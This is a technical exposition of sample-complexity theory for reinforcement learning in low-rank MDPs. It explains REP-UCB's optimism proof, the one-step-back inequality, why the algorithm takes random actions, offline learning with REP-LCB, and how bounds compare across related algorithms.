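Every pair on a simulated path has a predecessor, except the one at the start. Let x be some state-action pair, and let e(x) be the average error at the next step, when the learned model generates the next state and π chooses the action there:

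e(x) = ∑ P̂(s′|x) π(a′|s′) f(s′, a′),

summing over s′ and a′. The average error then splits into a part from the start of the episode and a part from all later steps:

E[f(s, a)] = (1 − γ)E_start[f] + γE[e(x)],

where x has the same distribution as (s, a).

The error f is not linear in φ̂, but e is. Substituting P̂(s′|x) = μ̂(s′)ᵀφ̂(x) gives

e(x) = φ̂(x)ᵀw, with w = ∑ μ̂(s′) π(a′|s′) f(s′, a′).

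The vector w is the same for every x. Values are linear in a linear MDP for the same reason: any average over the next state is linear in the features of the current pair, whatever function one is averaging. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality now applies as it did for LSVI-UCB:

e(x) ≤ √(φ̂(x)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ̂(x)) × √(wᵀΣw).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix that the agent would get on average if it collected the data set D many times over. The elliptical norm of φ̂(x) is what the bonus measures, so everything depends on the size of wᵀΣw. Multiplying it out gives

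wᵀΣw = nE_D[e(x)²] + λ‖w‖²,

where E_D is the average over the distribution of pairs in D. This quantity is small if the model's errors are small one step after the pairs that the agent has sampled.

The agent has data about exactly those next steps, because it takes a second random action after each sampled pair and records the result in D′. There is one complication. The average e(x) uses next states that the model predicts, while D′ contains next states that really occurred. Switching from one to the other changes e(x) by at most 2f(x), and maximum likelihood keeps the sum of f² over D at order L. After the switch, the relevant errors are those on D′, whose squares also add up to order L. The random actions again cost a factor of A, and the length limits on μ̂ give ‖w‖² ≤ 4d. Up to constants,

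wᵀΣw ≤ AL + L + λd.

This is the expression for α² that the agent uses in its bonus, apart from a factor of γ. Uehara and colleagues call the result the one-step-back inequality for the learned model and prove it with any bounded function in place of f.

The inequality uses the average matrix Σ, but the agent computes its bonus with Σ̂, the matrix of the samples it actually drew, so the argument also needs a concentration lemma. Under this lemma, if λ is of order d ln(n|Φ|/δ), then with high probability the two matrices give the same elliptical norms up to constant factors, for every round, every pair and every map in Φ. The lemma for a single fixed map comes from a 2021 paper by Zanette and colleagues, and Uehara and colleagues extend it to the whole class with a union bound.

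Huang and colleagues do not need this lemma. Their agent fits its model to windows of two consecutive transitions, and they bound the error on the second transition when the learned model generates the state in between. The starting pairs of these windows are the samples the agent actually drew, so the sum of e(x)² over the samples is at most of order AL. This argument does not require switching between predicted and real next states or between Σ̂ and Σ.

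Little in the argument depends on the details of REP-UCB. *Learning Adversarial Low-rank Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Transition and Full-information Feedback* (2023) proves near-optimism in much the same way for rewards that an adversary may change between episodes. *Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-rank MDPs* (2023) seeks a high average return over the worst episodes, using policies that depend on a running budget as well as the state. The one-step-back inequality still holds in that setting after averaging over the budget at each state-action pair.

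### What the bonus at a pair pays for

Putting the pieces together gives, for every pair x and up to constants,

γe(x) ≤ b̂(x).

The bonus at x covers the model's expected error at the next step of a path simulated by the model. It has no fixed relation to the model's error at x itself.

The argument for linear MDPs fails in the case where the agent has never tried some pair z, but the learned map gives z the same features as pairs it has sampled often. The bonus at z is then small, even though the model's error there is 2. This error can affect the estimated value of π only if π reaches z inside the learned model. Suppose π reaches z from a doorway x. The model predicts that the robot will enter z's room with probability q, and π then takes z's action.

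Suppose 2,000 of the samples in D have the same learned features as x, and all the others have features orthogonal to them. The model's predictions depend only on the features, so it predicts the same chance q of entering the room after each of those 2,000 samples. If that prediction is right, the robot entered the room about 2,000q times and, with four actions to choose from, then tried z about 500q times. But it has never tried z, so q must be small. If the prediction is wrong, it is wrong for all 2,000 sampled transitions, and maximum likelihood estimation would have produced a different model unless the error was small.

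With A = 4, d = 10 and L = 20 as before, and γ and all constants set to 1, the squares of e over the 2,000 samples add up to at most AL + L = 100. So e(x) is at most √(100/2,000), or about 0.22, while the bonus at x is 46/√2,200, or about 0.98. If the agent had no samples like x, e(x) could be as large as 2, but the bonus would then also be 2.

So if the policy reaches an error through familiar state-action pairs, that error would have shown up in the data, and if it reaches one through unfamiliar pairs, it collects a large bonus on the way.

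Zhou and colleagues' algorithm for constrained problems depends on the same mechanism. It computes the covariance matrix from both D and D′, which makes the bonus smaller at pairs that resemble those in D′. For the bonus to remain large enough, the model must also be accurate one step after the pairs in D′. The agent therefore records a third transition after each roll-in. It uses this transition to fit the model but leaves it out of the covariance matrix, because including it would require a fourth transition.

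### Where the cap goes

REP-UCB caps its bonus at 2, and the proof has to account for the cap. This is easy to do for each pair separately. Since f never exceeds 2, neither does e(x), so any upper bound on e(x) remains valid when capped at 2.

The proof by Uehara and colleagues instead averages the error and the elliptical norms over all pairs first and restores the cap afterwards, which is not valid in general. Suppose that α times the norm is 0 at half of the pairs and 10 at the other half. Its average is 5, which would allow an average error of 2, but the bonuses, capped at 2, average only 1. The lemma still holds because the one-step-back inequality holds at each x separately, so one can apply the cap at each x before averaging, as Huang and colleagues do. Zhou and colleagues avoid the issue by setting the cap to at least α/√λ. No elliptical norm can exceed 1/√λ, so their cap never takes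 effect.

### The shortfall from the first step

At the start of an episode, there is no earlier pair whose bonus could cover the model's error, which causes the shortfall in the lemma.

The agent does have data about starting states. Every roll-in stops before its first action with probability 1 − γ, so at least that fraction of the samples in D comes from the starting distribution. The average of f² over D is at most about L/n. Over starting states and the actions of π it can be larger by a factor of A/(1 − γ), where the A again comes from the random actions, so that

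(1 − γ)E_start[f] ≤ √((1 − γ)AL/n).

Dividing by 1 − γ, as the simulation lemma requires, gives the shortfall √(AL/((1 − γ)n)).

With γ = 0.99, A = 4, L held at 20 and a constant of 1, the allowed shortfall is √(8,000/n) after n rounds. True values lie between 0 and 1, so the lemma rules nothing out for the first 8,000 rounds. The allowed shortfall drops to 0.1 after 800,000 rounds.

The agent could remove the shortfall by adding the same amount to every estimate, but this would not change which policy has the highest estimated value.

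It does matter when the agent needs a guarantee about one policy on its own. The one-step-back inequality bounds the size of the model's error, so the argument also works in the opposite direction. An agent that subtracts the bonus from the reward, instead of adding it, overestimates each policy by no more than a shortfall of the same kind. Uehara and colleagues use this to learn from a fixed data set, where the agent cannot explore and should avoid policies that the data do not cover. Zhou and colleagues use it to check a safety constraint. They subtract the bonus when computing a policy's value for the safety measure, then subtract the shortfall from the result. With high probability this gives a lower bound on the true value, so if it exceeds the required threshold, the policy satisfies the constraint in expectation.

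### Why the averages are over the learned model

The simulation lemma has a second form, which takes the outer average over pairs that π visits in the real environment and uses the estimated values inside the bracket. Both forms equal V̂^π − V^π exactly, but only the form used above leads to near-optimism.

The estimate is optimistic because of the step back. In the real environment, the next state is drawn from P(s′|x) = μ*(s′)ᵀφ*(x), so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives an elliptical norm of φ*(x). The agent can't compute a bonus from this norm because it doesn't know φ*, and it can't substitute the norm of φ̂(x) because the two norms may be very different. In the learned model, the next-state distribution depends on φ̂(x) instead, so the inequality gives a norm of φ̂(x), which the agent can compute.

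Another drawback of the real-environment form here is that it would multiply the model's error by the estimated values, which include future bonuses and can be as large as about 2/(1 − γ), or 200 when γ = 0.99. With the true values inside the bracket, the multiplier is at most 1. Uehara and colleagues accept the larger multiplier in the other half of their analysis, where they bound how much the agent overestimates πₙ. A norm of φ* is useful there because φ* stays fixed while φ̂ changes.

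### What remains of the step-by-step induction

The induction for tabular and linear MDPs keeps Q̂ above Q* at every state-action pair. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) shows that if the bonus bounds the model's error at every pair, then each new action-value estimate lies between the exact Bellman update and that update plus twice the bonus.

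Uehara and colleagues call their own proof fundamentally different, since it compares two averages and never looks at an individual action value. Huang and colleagues show that a weaker induction is still possible. In their setting, with a fixed horizon H and rewards of up to 1 per step, the estimated action value of any policy at step h satisfies

Q̂ₕ^π(s, a) ≥ Qₕ^π(s, a) − (H − h)fₕ(s, a),

where fₕ is half of REP-UCB's f and so at most 1.

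To prove this, assume it holds at step h + 1. The estimate at (s, a) can then be too low for two reasons. The model may be wrong about the next state, which lowers the estimate by at most (H − h)fₕ(s, a) because H − h steps of reward remain. The estimates at the next step may also be too low, by an average of at most H − h − 1 times the model's error there. The average of that error is e(s, a), which the one-step-back inequality bounds by the unscaled bonus at (s, a). Huang and colleagues multiply the bonus by 3H, which more than offsets this second shortfall, so only the model's error at (s, a) is left.

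The inequality also implies that the estimates may not be optimistic at pairs the model gets wrong, where they can be too low by an amount proportional to the error. The bonus one step earlier makes up for this shortfall. The first step has no earlier bonus, so the estimate there can be too low by H − 1 times the model's error at the starting state.

### Optimism from a set of candidates

Optimism only at the start of an episode predates REP-UCB. *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (Jiang et al., 2016) introduced OLIVE, an algorithm that is optimistic in this way without any bonus. The agent keeps a set of candidate value functions, called a version space. In each round, it picks the candidate that predicts the highest value at the start and follows that candidate's greedy policy. If the policy earns what the candidate predicted, the agent stops. Otherwise,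 the candidate must violate the Bellman equation on average at some step. The agent collects data at that step and discards every candidate with a large average violation there.

Optimism follows almost immediately because the true value function Q* satisfies the Bellman equation everywhere. The agent therefore never discards Q*, so the most optimistic remaining candidate must predict at least the true optimal value. The proof doesn't need to compare an error with a bonus at any state-action pair.

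Low rank limits the number of rounds. In a low-rank MDP, the average violations at a given step depend on the agent's policy only through d numbers. Without sampling noise, each round that discards candidates at that step adds a linearly independent constraint in a d-dimensional space, so there can be at most d such rounds.

Bilinear-UCB, an algorithm for a broader class of problems, also relies on optimism. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) compares a version of it with UCB-VI and LSVI-UCB. In all three, optimism limits the agent's loss to errors on the path it follows, but in Bilinear-UCB the estimate is optimistic only on average over starting states.

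These methods also need less data in theory. *Bellman Eluder Dimension* (2021) gives a bound for OLIVE of order H³d²A ln|F|/ε² samples, where |F| is the number of candidate value functions, whereas the bound for REP-UCB grows with d⁴.

The obstacle is the computation needed to find the most optimistic candidate among all those consistent with the data. Huang and colleagues analyse the corresponding search over models. The best general method they know of lays a fine grid over the set of models, discards the grid points that fit the data badly and plans in each of the rest. Ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent, the grid contains about 2 to the power d² models, which is about 10³⁰ for d = 10. They point out that nobody has proved that this much computation is necessary. REP-UCB fits one model per round and plans in it once, and the bonus makes the estimates from this model nearly as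 optimistic as those from a search over all the candidates.

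## Why does the algorithm collect data with random actions?

REP-UCB plans with a bonus, but it also ends every roll-in with two actions drawn uniformly from all A actions. It needs these random actions because a bonus computed from the learned features φ̂ can be small at a state-action pair the agent has never tried. If the policy also avoids that pair, only random actions will collect the data that could correct the model. LSVI-UCB never acts at random, because its bonuses are enough to make it explore.

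### What the agent records

Each roll-in stops in a state s. The agent then takes two random actions, a and a′, which produce the triples (s, a, s′) and (s′, a′, s″). It fits the model to both triples but adds only the pair (s, a) to the covariance matrix.

The agent leaves (s′, a′) out of the matrix because the episode ends at s″. A small bonus at a pair means that the model is accurate one step later, so a pair should count as sampled only if the agent also has data about what happens after it. The action a′ provides that data for (s, a), but the agent takes no action at s″ that would provide it for (s′, a′).

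### The factor A

Both random actions rely on the same inequality. For any policy π, any state s and any function g that is never negative,

∑ π(a|s) g(s, a) ≤ A × (1/A) ∑ g(s, a),

where both sums run over the actions. It holds because no probability π(a|s) exceeds 1. On the right is A times the average of g under a uniform action, so data from random actions bound the error on the actions of every policy at once. This technique is called importance weighting, and the factor A is its price.

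The factor can't be smaller in general. Suppose the model is perfect on three of four actions and completely wrong on the fourth, where its error f is 2. Then f² averages 1 under uniformly random actions and 4 under a policy that always takes the fourth.

Suppose the robot has reached a four-exit junction 20 times. If it chose an exit uniformly at random each time, the probability that it never tried the right-hand exit is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. If it went left 97% of the time and took each other exit 1% of the time, the probability is 82%. A policy that always goes left never tries the right-hand exit, however many times the robot returns.

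In that last case the inequality fails whatever factor replaces A, because the average squared error over the data can be 0 while the error of a policy that goes right is 4. Maximum likelihood doesn't help, since a model that is wrong only about the right-hand exit fits the data exactly as well as the true model.

The one-step-back inequality, on which near-optimism is based, can fail for the same reason. Take A = 4, d = 10 and L = 20 as before, and suppose 2,000 pairs in D share the same learned features and all lead to the junction. If a′ were always "left", the model could still be wrong about "right". For a policy that goes right, the error one step after each of those pairs would be 2, so the squared errors would add up to 2,000 × 2² = 8,000. For the proof to hold, this sum must stay below α², which is about 2,080. The bonus at the pairs leading to the junction would be only 0.98, too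 small to cover the error of 2.

If a′ had been chosen uniformly at random, the robot would have gone right about 500 times, and a completely wrong prediction would have added about 2,000 to the sum of squared errors on the data. Maximum likelihood keeps that sum near L, so the agent would have rejected the model long before then.

### What each random action is for

The action a′ makes the model accurate in the states that follow (s, a). The roll-ins can't be relied on for this, because a random a may lead somewhere that the agent's policies never go. Suppose that under every policy so far, the robot has walked past the door of a storeroom without entering. In a quarter of the rounds that stop at the door, the robot enters by chance. After enough rounds, D contains many "at the door, go in" pairs, and the bonus at such pairs is small. The model's errors inside the storeroom must be small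 enough for that bonus to offset, and the only data from there come from a′.

The action a matters mostly in the other half of the analysis, where Uehara and colleagues bound how much the agent overestimates the value of πₙ. They need the average bonus and average model error along the path of πₙ in the real environment, and they relate both to the states where earlier roll-ins stopped. In those states, πₙ may take actions that no earlier policy took.

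For the model error, the bound again comes from maximum likelihood and importance weighting. For the bonus, it comes from a short calculation. Over the pairs in D, the squared elliptical norms add up to

∑ φ̂ᵀΣ̂⁻¹φ̂ = trace(Σ̂⁻¹(Σ̂ − λI)) ≤ d,

whatever the current map is. Bonuses are therefore small on average over the pairs in D. If D held only actions that earlier policies chose, this would reveal nothing about the bonuses of the actions that πₙ prefers. Because a is uniform, the average squared bonus over those actions is at most A times the average over D.

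This half of the proof doesn't need a′. A roll-in can stop after any number of steps, so the states where roll-ins stop already include the successors of other such states, in the right proportions up to a factor of γ.

Each random action thus contributes one factor of A to the number of episodes. The factor from a′ is inside α², which is proportional to A + d². The factor from a multiplies α², giving A(A + d²). Uehara and colleagues simplify this to A²d², which gives the A² in their published bound. With A = 4 and d = 10, A(A + d²) is 416 and A²d² is 1,600.

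Huang and colleagues explain the two random actions similarly. Their algorithm, Opt-AC, runs H − 1 episodes per round, one for each starting step j. In episode j, the agent follows its policy for j − 1 steps and then chooses its actions uniformly at random at steps j and j + 1. They write that the random action at step j + 1 helps to estimate the transitions there, and so to learn the features, while the one at step j "helps to define the uncertainty" at that step. Like REP-UCB, Opt-AC builds its covariance matrix only from the state-action pairs with the earlier random action. The factor A appears at the same two places in their proof.

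(The random actions also complicate any count of the reward lost during learning, since πₙ would not have taken them.)

### Choosing where to take the random actions

Two random actions are useful only in states that the agent reaches. REP-UCB reaches them with policies optimized for reward and bonus together. Other algorithms choose their roll-in policies differently, which affects how much data they need.

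*Improved Sample Complexity for Reward-free Reinforcement Learning under Low-rank MDPs* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2023) presents RAFFLE, the algorithm most similar to REP-UCB. RAFFLE has no reward while it explores, so it plans with the bonus alone. Each round consists of H episodes, one for each step h. In each episode, the agent rolls in and then takes two random actions, the second at step h (for h = 1 there is room for only one). RAFFLE fits the model of step h to the transition after the second action. The covariance matrix for step h instead uses state-action pairs from the next episode of the round, where the action at step h is the first of the two random actions.

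Cheng and colleagues show that the largest total bonus any policy can collect in the learned model bounds the model's error under every policy, up to a constant and a term that shrinks with n. The agent computes this total when it plans, so it can stop exploring as soon as the total is small enough. It then keeps the last model and uses it to plan for any reward function it receives. REP-UCB has no such stopping test, and its guarantee applies to a random mixture of all its policies.

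FLAMBE has the same goal as RAFFLE but explores with a policy cover, a set of policies in which, for every state, at least one policy reaches that state with at least a fixed fraction of the highest probability any policy can achieve. Given a cover for some step, the agent can collect data by picking a policy from it at random, following that policy to the step and taking a uniformly random action there. FLAMBE runs a batch of episodes for each step before computing new policies, whereas RAFFLE runs one episode per step and replans. Cheng and colleagues attribute part of their improvement to this difference. FLAMBE's bound grows with A⁹ and RAFFLE's with A(A + d²).

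MOFFLE, which Modi and colleagues introduced in 2021, also builds covers one step at a time from batches of episodes. It learns φ̂ without μ̂, so it has no model to simulate. Its guarantee requires the features to be non-negative, as in a latent-variable model, and every latent state to be reachable with at least some minimum probability. Later papers give different figures for how the amount of data it needs grows with A. The power of A is 5 according to Cheng and colleagues, 13 according to Uehara and colleagues, 14 according to Huang and colleagues, and 32 according to Mhammedi, Block and colleagues in *Efficient Model-Free Exploration in Low-Rank MDPs*. The last figure is for a variant that needs more data but solves an easier optimization problem, which explains at least some of the spread.

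### Barycentric spanners

Mhammedi and colleagues obtain a cover with only d policies per step. Their algorithm, SpanRL, doesn't learn μ̂ either, but it doesn't require non-negative features. It represents each policy π by its average feature vector E_π[φ(s, a)] at a given step and looks for a barycentric spanner of these vectors. A barycentric spanner is a set of d vectors, chosen from the vectors to be spanned, such that each of the others is a linear combination of those d vectors with coefficients between −C and C.

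Suppose d = 2, one policy has the average features (1, 0), another has (0, 1), and all the others lie on the line between them. The first two vectors form a spanner with C = 1. The vectors (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5) also span the plane, but writing (0, 1) in terms of them gives

(0, 1) = 6 × (0.5, 0.5) − 5 × (0.6, 0.4),

so they need C = 6. A spanner with a small C consists of policies whose features are far apart.

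The spanner policies cover the states of the next step. In a low-rank MDP, the probability that a policy π reaches the state s′ next is μ*(s′)ᵀE_π[φ*(s, a)], which is linear in π's average features. If those features are a combination of d spanner vectors with coefficients of at most C, the probability is the same combination of the spanner policies' probabilities, so at least one spanner policy reaches s′ with at least 1/(Cd) of π's probability. SpanRL uses C = 2, so with d = 10 the fraction is 1/20, or 1/40 after Mhammedi and colleagues allow for estimation errors.

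To find the spanner, the agent repeatedly searches for the policy that maximizes some linear function of the average features. It needs about d log(d/ε) searches, where ε is the required accuracy, and it uses real episodes for them because it has no model to plan in.

The agent doesn't know φ*, so it computes the spanner with a learned map φ̂ for step h. It follows each spanner policy through step h and then takes a random action at step h + 1. The resulting policies cover the states at step h + 2. The agent takes another random action there to collect data for the next feature map, so data collection again ends with two uniformly random actions. SpanRL's final cover guarantees a fraction of 1/(4Ad), which is 1/160 for A = 4 and d = 10.

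Like REP-UCB, SpanRL must use a feature map that is accurate only on average over the data. Mhammedi and colleagues suggest that spanners tolerate this well because they depend only on the average of the features, whereas elliptical bonuses depend on the average of φφᵀ. They leave a fuller explanation to future work. Their guarantee relies on a reachability assumption, that some policy reaches each state s with probability at least η times the length of μ*(s), and the number of episodes grows like 1/η². They report that a later version removes this assumption but needs more data, though still a polynomial amount.

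The table compares the designs. The last column gives the factor by which the bound on the total number of episodes grows with A.

| Algorithm | Episodes per round | Dependence on A |
|---|---|---|
| REP-UCB | 1 | A² |
| Opt-AC | H − 1 | A² |
| RAFFLE | H | A(A + d²) |
| SpanRL | several batches for each step, in a single pass | A⁴ |
| FLAMBE | a batch for each step | A⁹ |
| MOFFLE | a batch for each step | A⁵ to A³², depending on the variant and the source |

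Going from four actions to eight multiplies the bound by 4 for REP-UCB, by 16 for SpanRL and by 512 for FLAMBE. The number of episodes per round is a poor basis for comparison by itself, because it depends on how each algorithm models the transitions. REP-UCB needs only one episode per round because it assumes that the transition probabilities are the same at every step, so data from a roll-in of any length can train a single model. Opt-AC and RAFFLE learn a separate model for each step and need data for each.

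### Many actions and continuous actions

Cheng and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the factor A in the worst case. For every algorithm, there is a low-rank MDP in which it needs on the order of HdA/ε² episodes to find an ε-optimal policy. LSVI-UCB, which is given the features, has no factor of A in its bound, so for large A, learning is strictly harder when the features are unknown.

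If the agent knows φ, it needs to try at most about d actions with linearly independent features in a given state and can work out the effects of the rest, but if it doesn't know φ, it can't tell which actions resemble each other until it has tried them. The proof uses environments where some actions lead through a tree to many states, and the others, of which there can be arbitrarily many, determine which environment the agent is in.

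When the number of actions A is smaller than d², RAFFLE's factor A(A + d²) grows in proportion to A, as the lower bound does, so no other design could scale much better with A than uniform actions do. For larger A, such as 1,000 actions with d = 10, the A² term dominates RAFFLE's factor, while the lower bound still grows only in proportion to A.

None of these guarantees applies to continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. A uniform draw almost never produces the exact angle a given policy would choose, so the ratio in the importance-weighting step is infinite. Restricting the agent to a grid of actions makes their number finite but often enormous. For an arm with seven joints and ten settings per joint, a random draw has a one in ten million chance of producing any particular action.

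The argument still works for policies that are random enough. If a policy's probability density never exceeds C times the uniform density, the factor from importance weighting is C instead of A. For instance, a policy that spreads its choice evenly over a tenth of the steering range has C = 10. But the agent would have to plan using only such policies, and its guarantee would compare it only with the best of them, which may still perform badly on a task that requires precise steering.

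Another option is to assume that similar actions have similar effects, which restricts the environment in a way the low-rank assumption doesn't. Huang and colleagues test a variant of Opt-AC on simulated robots with continuous actions, but their theorem requires a finite set of actions, so it doesn't cover those tests.

### Learning from data that the agent did not collect

Sometimes the agent can't choose actions while it learns. It may receive only a log of n transitions that another controller, the behavior policy π_b, recorded earlier. Uehara and colleagues adapt their method to this setting in REP-LCB. It fits the model once by maximum likelihood, builds Σ̂ from all the logged pairs, and computes the same capped elliptical term b̂ as REP-UCB. Then it plans with the reward r − b̂ instead of r + b̂.

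The log contains no uniform actions, so the importance-weighting factor becomes

ω = max 1/π_b(a|s),

where the maximum is over all states and actions. A uniform behavior policy has ω = A, and every other policy has a larger ω, because it must give some action a probability below 1/A. The policy that goes left 97% of the time and takes the other three exits 1% of the time each has ω = 100. If π_b never takes some action in some state, ω is infinite and the guarantee is empty.

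REP-LCB sets α² to order (ω + d²)γL, with L = ln(|M|/δ). It doesn't need a second data set like D′, because Uehara and colleagues assume that the logged pairs follow the discounted distribution of states and actions under π_b. The log therefore already contains data about what happens one step after the pairs in it.

Subtracting b̂ from the reward changes which policy the data have to cover. It makes the agent's estimates nearly pessimistic, so its chosen policy π̂ is at least about as good as estimated. No other policy π has a higher estimate, so the agent can do worse than π only to the extent that it underestimates π. The size of that underestimate depends on the penalties and model errors along the path of π, so the data need to cover π but not every policy the agent might have considered. An agent that added b̂ to the reward might choose a policy that leads into an unexplored region,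 and it would have no way of collecting the missing data.

Uehara and colleagues measure coverage by the relative condition number

C_π = max over x of (xᵀE_π[φ*φ*ᵀ]x) / (xᵀE_log[φ*φ*ᵀ]x),

where E_π averages over the pairs that π visits and E_log over the distribution of the logged pairs. It is large if π relies on some feature direction much more than the log does. With high probability, every policy π satisfies

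V^π − V^π̂ ≤ c × ωd²/(1 − γ)² × √(C_π L/n),

where c is a constant. This holds even for policies whose actions depend on the whole history of the episode.

Suppose 90% of the logged pairs have true features (1, 0) and 10% have (0, 1). A policy that spends half its time in each direction has C_π = 0.5/0.1 = 5. A policy that only visits pairs with features (0, 1) has C_π = 10, so under the bound the agent needs twice as much data to compete with it as with the first policy. If the log contained nothing in the direction (0, 1), C_π would be infinite for both policies. The guarantee would still hold for policies that stay in the direction (1, 0), so the agent could learn to match a mediocre policy that the log covers well, even with no data about the best one.

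Coverage is a much weaker requirement when measured in features than when measured pair by pair. Suppose a policy always visits one pair with features (1, 0), and that pair makes up a millionth of the log. The pair is a million times as frequent under the policy as in the log, but C_π is only 1/0.9, or about 1.1, because many other pairs in the log have the same features.

The behavior policy's choice of actions can matter even more than C_π, because the amount of data required grows with ω². For the same C_π, a log from the controller that goes left 97% of the time would have to be 625 times as long as a log from one that acts uniformly. If we know π_b, we can compute ω before using the log, but C_π depends on φ*, which is unknown.

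## How much data do the guarantees require?

With probability at least 1 − δ, REP-UCB returns a policy within ε of optimal after a number of environment steps of order

d⁴A² ln(|M|/δ) / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²),

times some further logarithms. Near-optimism supplies half of the proof. It implies that the policy πₙ loses at most the amount by which the agent overestimates its value, plus a small shortfall. It remains to show that the agent can't go on overestimating its own policies round after round.

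Using the second form of the simulation lemma, with its multiplier of about 2/(1 − γ) on the model error f, Uehara and colleagues bound the loss by averages over the pairs that πₙ visits in the real environment:

V^π* − V^πₙ ≤ E[b̂ₙ]/(1 − γ) + 2E[fₙ]/(1 − γ)² + shortfall.

A policy can therefore lose much only if the bonuses or model errors along its path are large. Both should shrink as the agent collects data along that path. The elliptical potential lemma does not directly prove this, because it requires a fixed map, while b̂ₙ and fₙ depend on the learned map φ̂ₙ, which changes with every refit.

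### Replacing the learned features with the true ones

The proof gets a fixed map by stepping back once more, this time in the real environment. Let g be either the bonus or the model error, or any other function with values between 0 and B. Let e*(x) be the average of g one step after the pair x, when the real environment generates the next state and πₙ chooses the action. The real transition probabilities are μ*(s′)ᵀφ*(x), so

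e*(x) = φ*(x)ᵀw, with w = ∑ μ*(s′) πₙ(a′|s′) g(s′, a′).

A refit may change g completely, but this affects only w. The features in the formula are always φ*(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

e*(x) ≤ √(φ*(x)ᵀΣ*⁻¹φ*(x)) × √(wᵀΣ*w),

where Σ* adds up the average φ*φ*ᵀ under each earlier policy, plus λI. The agent can't compute Σ* because it doesn't know φ*, but it never needs to, since Σ* appears only in the proof. Unlike the matrix behind the bonus, Σ* describes the actions that the earlier policies chose for themselves, without the random ones at the end of each roll-in.

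The second factor is small if g is small on the agent's data:

wᵀΣ*w ≤ (A/γ) × nE_D[g²] + λdB².

The factor A again comes from the random actions, and the factor 1/γ comes from using the states where roll-ins stop as next states. Uehara and colleagues call the result the one-step-back inequality for the true model. It is simpler than its counterpart for the learned model because the data contain real next states, so the proof doesn't have to switch from predicted ones. It also holds with certainty, whereas the earlier inequality holds only if maximum likelihood has produced an accurate model.

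The term nE_D[g²] is roughly the sum of g² over the data set. When g is the model error, maximum likelihood keeps this sum at order L. With B = 2, wᵀΣ*w is then of order AL + λd, which is α² again.

The trace bound limits the sum of the data's squared elliptical norms to at most d under any map, because each of the d axes of Σ̂ contributes less than 1. The squared bonuses therefore add up to at most α²d, and wᵀΣ*w is of order Aα²d.

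This bound limits how much harm constant refitting can do. Suppose that d = 2 and that 1,000 earlier roll-ins passed through pairs with the same true features as x. True features determine the distribution of the next state, so the state the robot reaches after x comes from the same distribution as the 1,000 states reached earlier. The latest map may assign large norms to some of the pairs stored at those states, but the squared norms sum to at most 2, so no more than eight pairs can have a norm of 0.5 or above. The robot is unlikely to arrive at a pair like one of those eight, even after allowing a factor of A for its choice of action. Refits can keep producing large bonuses only along paths with unfamiliar true features, and the agent can't keep finding those indefinitely.

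### Adding up the rounds

Because φ* never changes, each round leaves the earlier terms of Σ* unchanged and adds one matrix, the average of φ*φ*ᵀ under the latest policy. The regulariser λ also grows slowly, which only makes the norms smaller. By the elliptical potential lemma, the average elliptical norms of φ* along the agent's paths therefore sum to at most order √(dN) over N rounds, up to a logarithmic factor.

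The bonuses contribute this sum times √(Aα²d)/(1 − γ), and the model errors contribute it times α/(1 − γ)². Substituting α² = (A + d²)L gives a total loss of order

[d√(A(A + d²))/(1 − γ) + √(d(A + d²))/(1 − γ)²] × √(LN).

The shortfalls and the errors at the start of each episode also grow like √N, but with smaller coefficients.

Uehara and colleagues simplify the bracket by replacing A + d² with Ad² and then taking the larger power of each quantity, which leaves

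Ad²√(LN)/(1 − γ)².

(The printed statement of their lemma has A²d²/(1 − γ) instead. Its proof ends with the expression above, which is also the one that leads to their theorem.)

The output policy is a random mixture of π₁, …, π_N, so its loss is the total divided by N. Setting this equal to ε and solving for N gives

N of order d⁴A²L/((1 − γ)⁴ε²).

Each round takes one roll-in of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. The bound therefore scales with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ) when data is measured in episodes, and with the fifth power, as in the theorem, when it is measured in steps.

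The simplification makes the bound much looser. With d = 10, A = 4 and γ = 0.9, the two terms in the bracket are about 2,040 and 3,225, or 5,265 together, while the simplified expression is 40,000. The number of rounds depends on the square of this quantity, so the published bound is nearly 60 times as large as it would be without the last step of the proof.

### Four upper bounds and a lower bound

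Later papers have improved on this bound, but they measure horizon and reward differently. The table below gives the bounds in episodes, for a horizon of H steps and a total reward of at most 1 per episode.

Cheng and colleagues use the table's scale, and they convert REP-UCB's bound by replacing 1/(1 − γ) with H. Huang and colleagues allow a reward of up to 1 at every step, and their algorithm Opt-AC then needs H⁵d³A²/ε² episodes. An error of ε on the table's scale is an error of Hε on theirs, so the converted bound is H³d³A²/ε². All entries omit logarithmic factors, including the logarithm of the number of candidate models.

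| Algorithm | Episodes, up to constants and logarithms | With d = 10, A = 4, H = 10, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| FLAMBE | H²²d⁷A⁹/ε¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| REP-UCB | H⁵d⁴A²/ε² | 1.6 × 10¹² |
| RAFFLE | H³d²A(A + d²)/ε² | 4.2 × 10⁹ |
| Opt-AC | H³d³A²/ε² | 1.6 × 10⁹ |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | HdA/ε² | 4 × 10⁴ |

The powers of H are only roughly comparable, as Uehara and colleagues warn in their own comparison, because REP-UCB learns one model for all steps while most of the other algorithms learn a separate model for each step.

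In FLAMBE's row, ε is the average model error that Agarwal and colleagues allow at each step, not the loss of a policy. Cheng and colleagues note that a model with this error yields a policy within about Hε of optimal. To guarantee a policy within ε of optimal, FLAMBE would therefore need a model error of ε/H, which multiplies its bound by H¹⁰. RAFFLE's bound in the table is enough to guarantee either a model error of ε or a policy within ε of optimal.

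The lower bound is a result of Cheng and colleagues for environments with at least three actions and horizons longer than four steps. It has the same 1/ε² as the three newer algorithms, so no method can improve on how they scale with accuracy. In the example, however, it is 40,000 times smaller than Opt-AC's bound. This gap is a factor of H²d²A, and nobody knows how much of it better algorithms or better proofs could remove. (Huang and colleagues list the lower bound without converting it to their own reward scale, which makes the gap look wider by another factor of H².)

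### Where the improvements came from

The largest improvement is from FLAMBE to REP-UCB. According to their bounds, halving ε requires 1,024 times as much data for FLAMBE and four times as much for REP-UCB. Uehara and colleagues say FLAMBE's bound is worse because the algorithm separates exploration from the pursuit of reward.

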